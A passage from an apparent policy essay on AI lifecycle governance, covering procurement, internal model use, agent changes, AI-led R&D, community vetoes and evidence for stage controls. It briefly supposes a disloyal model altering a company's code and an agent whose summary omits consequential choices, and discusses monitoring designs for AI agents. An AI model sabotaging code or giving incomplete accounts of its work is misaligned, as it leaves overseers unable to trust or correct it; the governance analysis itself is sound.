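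NIST lists procurement among the tasks that belong to no particular stage. Making it a stage would give the buyer a formal decision point when it has the most bargaining power. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) goes further and proposes writing later checks into the purchase contract, which would guarantee access for auditors and specify events that require the buyer to commission the system again, as if it were new. A small city may not have the bargaining power to get such terms from a large provider, though several cities buying together might.

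### Use before release and change after it

A developer can use a model intensively before any customer sees it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that its staff used its most capable models extensively for research and engineering. A lifecycle that defines deployment as release to customers has no gate before this internal use, even though a faulty or disloyal model could already be altering the company's code.

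The simplest reply is to count the first internal use as a deployment. OpenAI partly does this by requiring alignment tests before its staff can widely use models of Astra's class as coding agents. An outside organisation can also examine internal use. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

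The public can check little of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. The assessment still has value because METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But a company that can choose its assessor and redact the evidence keeps considerable control over an outside check. A regulator with a legal right to the full version could check the reasoning better than the public can.

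AI agents pose a problem after release because their behaviour can change in more ways than an ordinary model's. An ordinary model's behaviour changes mainly when someone updates the model, its instructions or its settings. An agent's can also change when someone connects it to a new tool or when it stores something in its memory. Suppose the benefits office gives an agent access to ten tools, such as email, payment records and the appointment calendar. The agent can use 1,024 combinations of them (2<sup>10</sup>, counting the use of none), and each additional tool doubles the number, so testers can't try them all. Two agents with identical models may also treat the same applicant differently because one has saved a note that people from a certain hostel often misstate their rent.

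Prakash and colleagues describe hospitals where agents multiply across departments until nobody is sure who owns them, and where one agent's routine check can set off a process in another department. They propose listing every agent in a central register, with a named owner and a defined scope. For agents, it makes more sense to tie gates to changes than to dates. Connecting the benefits agent to the payment system would send it back to testing, even if its provider hadn't changed the model for a year. Staff would also need to inspect the agent's memory regularly, because it can add to that memory without approval.

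### When AI does the development work

Lifecycle models usually assume that people make the decisions in each stage. That is becoming less true at the companies that build the most capable models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. In September, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the company's estimate that its own model directed 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings from Anthropic's models.

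AI systems at Google DeepMind also help scientists design, train, debug and improve successor models, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called this a major factor in its growing capabilities.

None of this shows who makes the important decisions. A person may direct a project in detail, or type one sentence and leave the rest to the model. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent. It found that people typically made most decisions about what to do, while the agent made most decisions about how to do it. The sessions came from users of the product, so they may not represent work inside an AI laboratory.

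The division is less reassuring than it sounds, because many of the choices that can corrupt a system look like details of execution. An official might tell an agent to build a model that finds improper applications. The agent then has to decide whether to count unchecked applications as proper, and that choice made district B look four times as bad as district A. It also has to pick one of several equally accurate models, which determines whose homes inspectors visit. If the agent's summary mentions neither choice, the official who approves the work won't know the agent made them.

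Requiring a person to read everything is unlikely to work. If an engineer used to send a colleague ten changes a week and now sends 80, the colleague will either hold up the project or start approving changes without reading them. The organisation could reserve certain decisions for people, such as the target, the meaning of each label, the rule for discarding data, the threshold and the choice between similar models. The agent would have to stop and set out the options whenever it reached one of these decisions. For every other decision, a log could record the model version, the instruction the agent received and the alternatives it rejected, and reviewers could examine a random sample. Other AI systems could check the rest, preferably models from a different company, since a model may have the same faults as its successor.

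Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The company also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The published figures would help a regulator notice that people were losing control of a stage, but the regulator could not tell from them which decisions people had stopped making.

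### Who may decide

A lifecycle model can specify when an organisation should hold a review without specifying who can stop the project. Amsterdam consulted the Participation Council while the project was still easy to change, but the council could only advise and had no power to stop it.

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports that interviewees wanted oversight fitted to each phase of the lifecycle, and it names the groups responsible for each phase. That is more useful than a list of stages alone, but being responsible for a task doesn't give a group authority over the result. Mushkani and colleagues propose a community veto at checkpoints throughout the lifecycle, which would supply that authority. One participant in their workshops argued that without such a transfer of power, a system would reproduce existing hierarchies.

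A veto also has drawbacks. Smart Check's manager doubted that the Participation Council would ever have supported the project, however well it worked. A veto would then have let fifteen unelected people settle a question that also concerns other residents, including applicants whom caseworkers wrongly investigate. Amsterdam could have adopted a weaker rule, under which a formal objection from the Participation Council would suspend the project until the elected city council had debated it and voted. This would have let the welfare recipients force a public decision without making it themselves.

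Authority is also of little use to someone who lacks the relevant facts. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) starts from the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that nobody feels responsible for it. The paper argues that this happens partly because no single person knows enough to see that they should act. At the benefits office, an inspector knows that most files went unchecked, a developer knows how the model treats unchecked files, and an official knows what the scores will be used for. Each could approve their own part in good faith. Whoever holds the veto therefore needs the right to question all three, and enough time to do so before the gate decision is due.

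### Evidence that stage controls reduce harm

The Amsterdam case is among the best-documented examples, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. Stopping the pilot probably spared some applicants a needless investigation, since the model flagged more people than caseworkers had. It may not have reduced bias against women, because caseworkers also wrongly flagged women more often than men. Nobody knows how a similar city would have fared without the safeguards. Amsterdam's records also had gaps. When officials re-ran parts of their analysis for Lighthouse Reports, they couldn't reproduce the original split between training and test data.

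The largest numerical claim comes from a computer simulation by Prakash and colleagues. They estimated that, at the incident and detection rates they assumed, their controls for AI agents in hospitals would reduce incidents by 56–63% compared with no governance. They also estimated that about 80% of this benefit would disappear if an organisation started the governance programme and then let it stall.

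Evidence from working systems is scarce. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of real decisions at a public employment agency, notes that researchers have published few independent evaluations of the systems public bodies use. It mentions the Dutch government's SyRI system for detecting welfare fraud, which a court in The Hague found unlawful in 2020. The case shows that an outside authority can intervene late, but it doesn't show how much harm earlier checks would have prevented. Paz adds that AI rules are too new, and the data about them too scattered, to compare the way education researchers can compare universities.

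Successes are also hard to count, because a bad idea abandoned during problem framing leaves no victims to study and organisations rarely publish what they decided not to build. Failures lead to court cases and inquiries, so the public record probably makes early controls look less effective than they are. But organisations that adopt careful controls may have been more careful from the start, which would make the controls look more effective than they are.

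Governments could learn more by introducing controls in some places before others. Suppose a country has 40 benefits offices that plan to use similar models. It could choose 20 at random to have outsiders relabel a sample of their data before training, and require the same of the other 20 a year later. Researchers would then compare how many honest applicants each group investigated in the first year, using random inspections so that the models' selections didn't distort the count. With 40 offices, the trial might detect only large effects.

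Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn against waiting for such results before introducing any regulation. They point out that defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels also called for more evidence to delay action, and they argue that AI regulation should first aim to produce evidence. Logs, incident reports and access for researchers fit that aim well because they are useful even if a particular gate doesn't work. The argument helps less in choosing between expensive controls, such as a veto for affected communities or a government evaluator inside every large AI company, because a government that adopts one still has to find out whether it was worth the cost.
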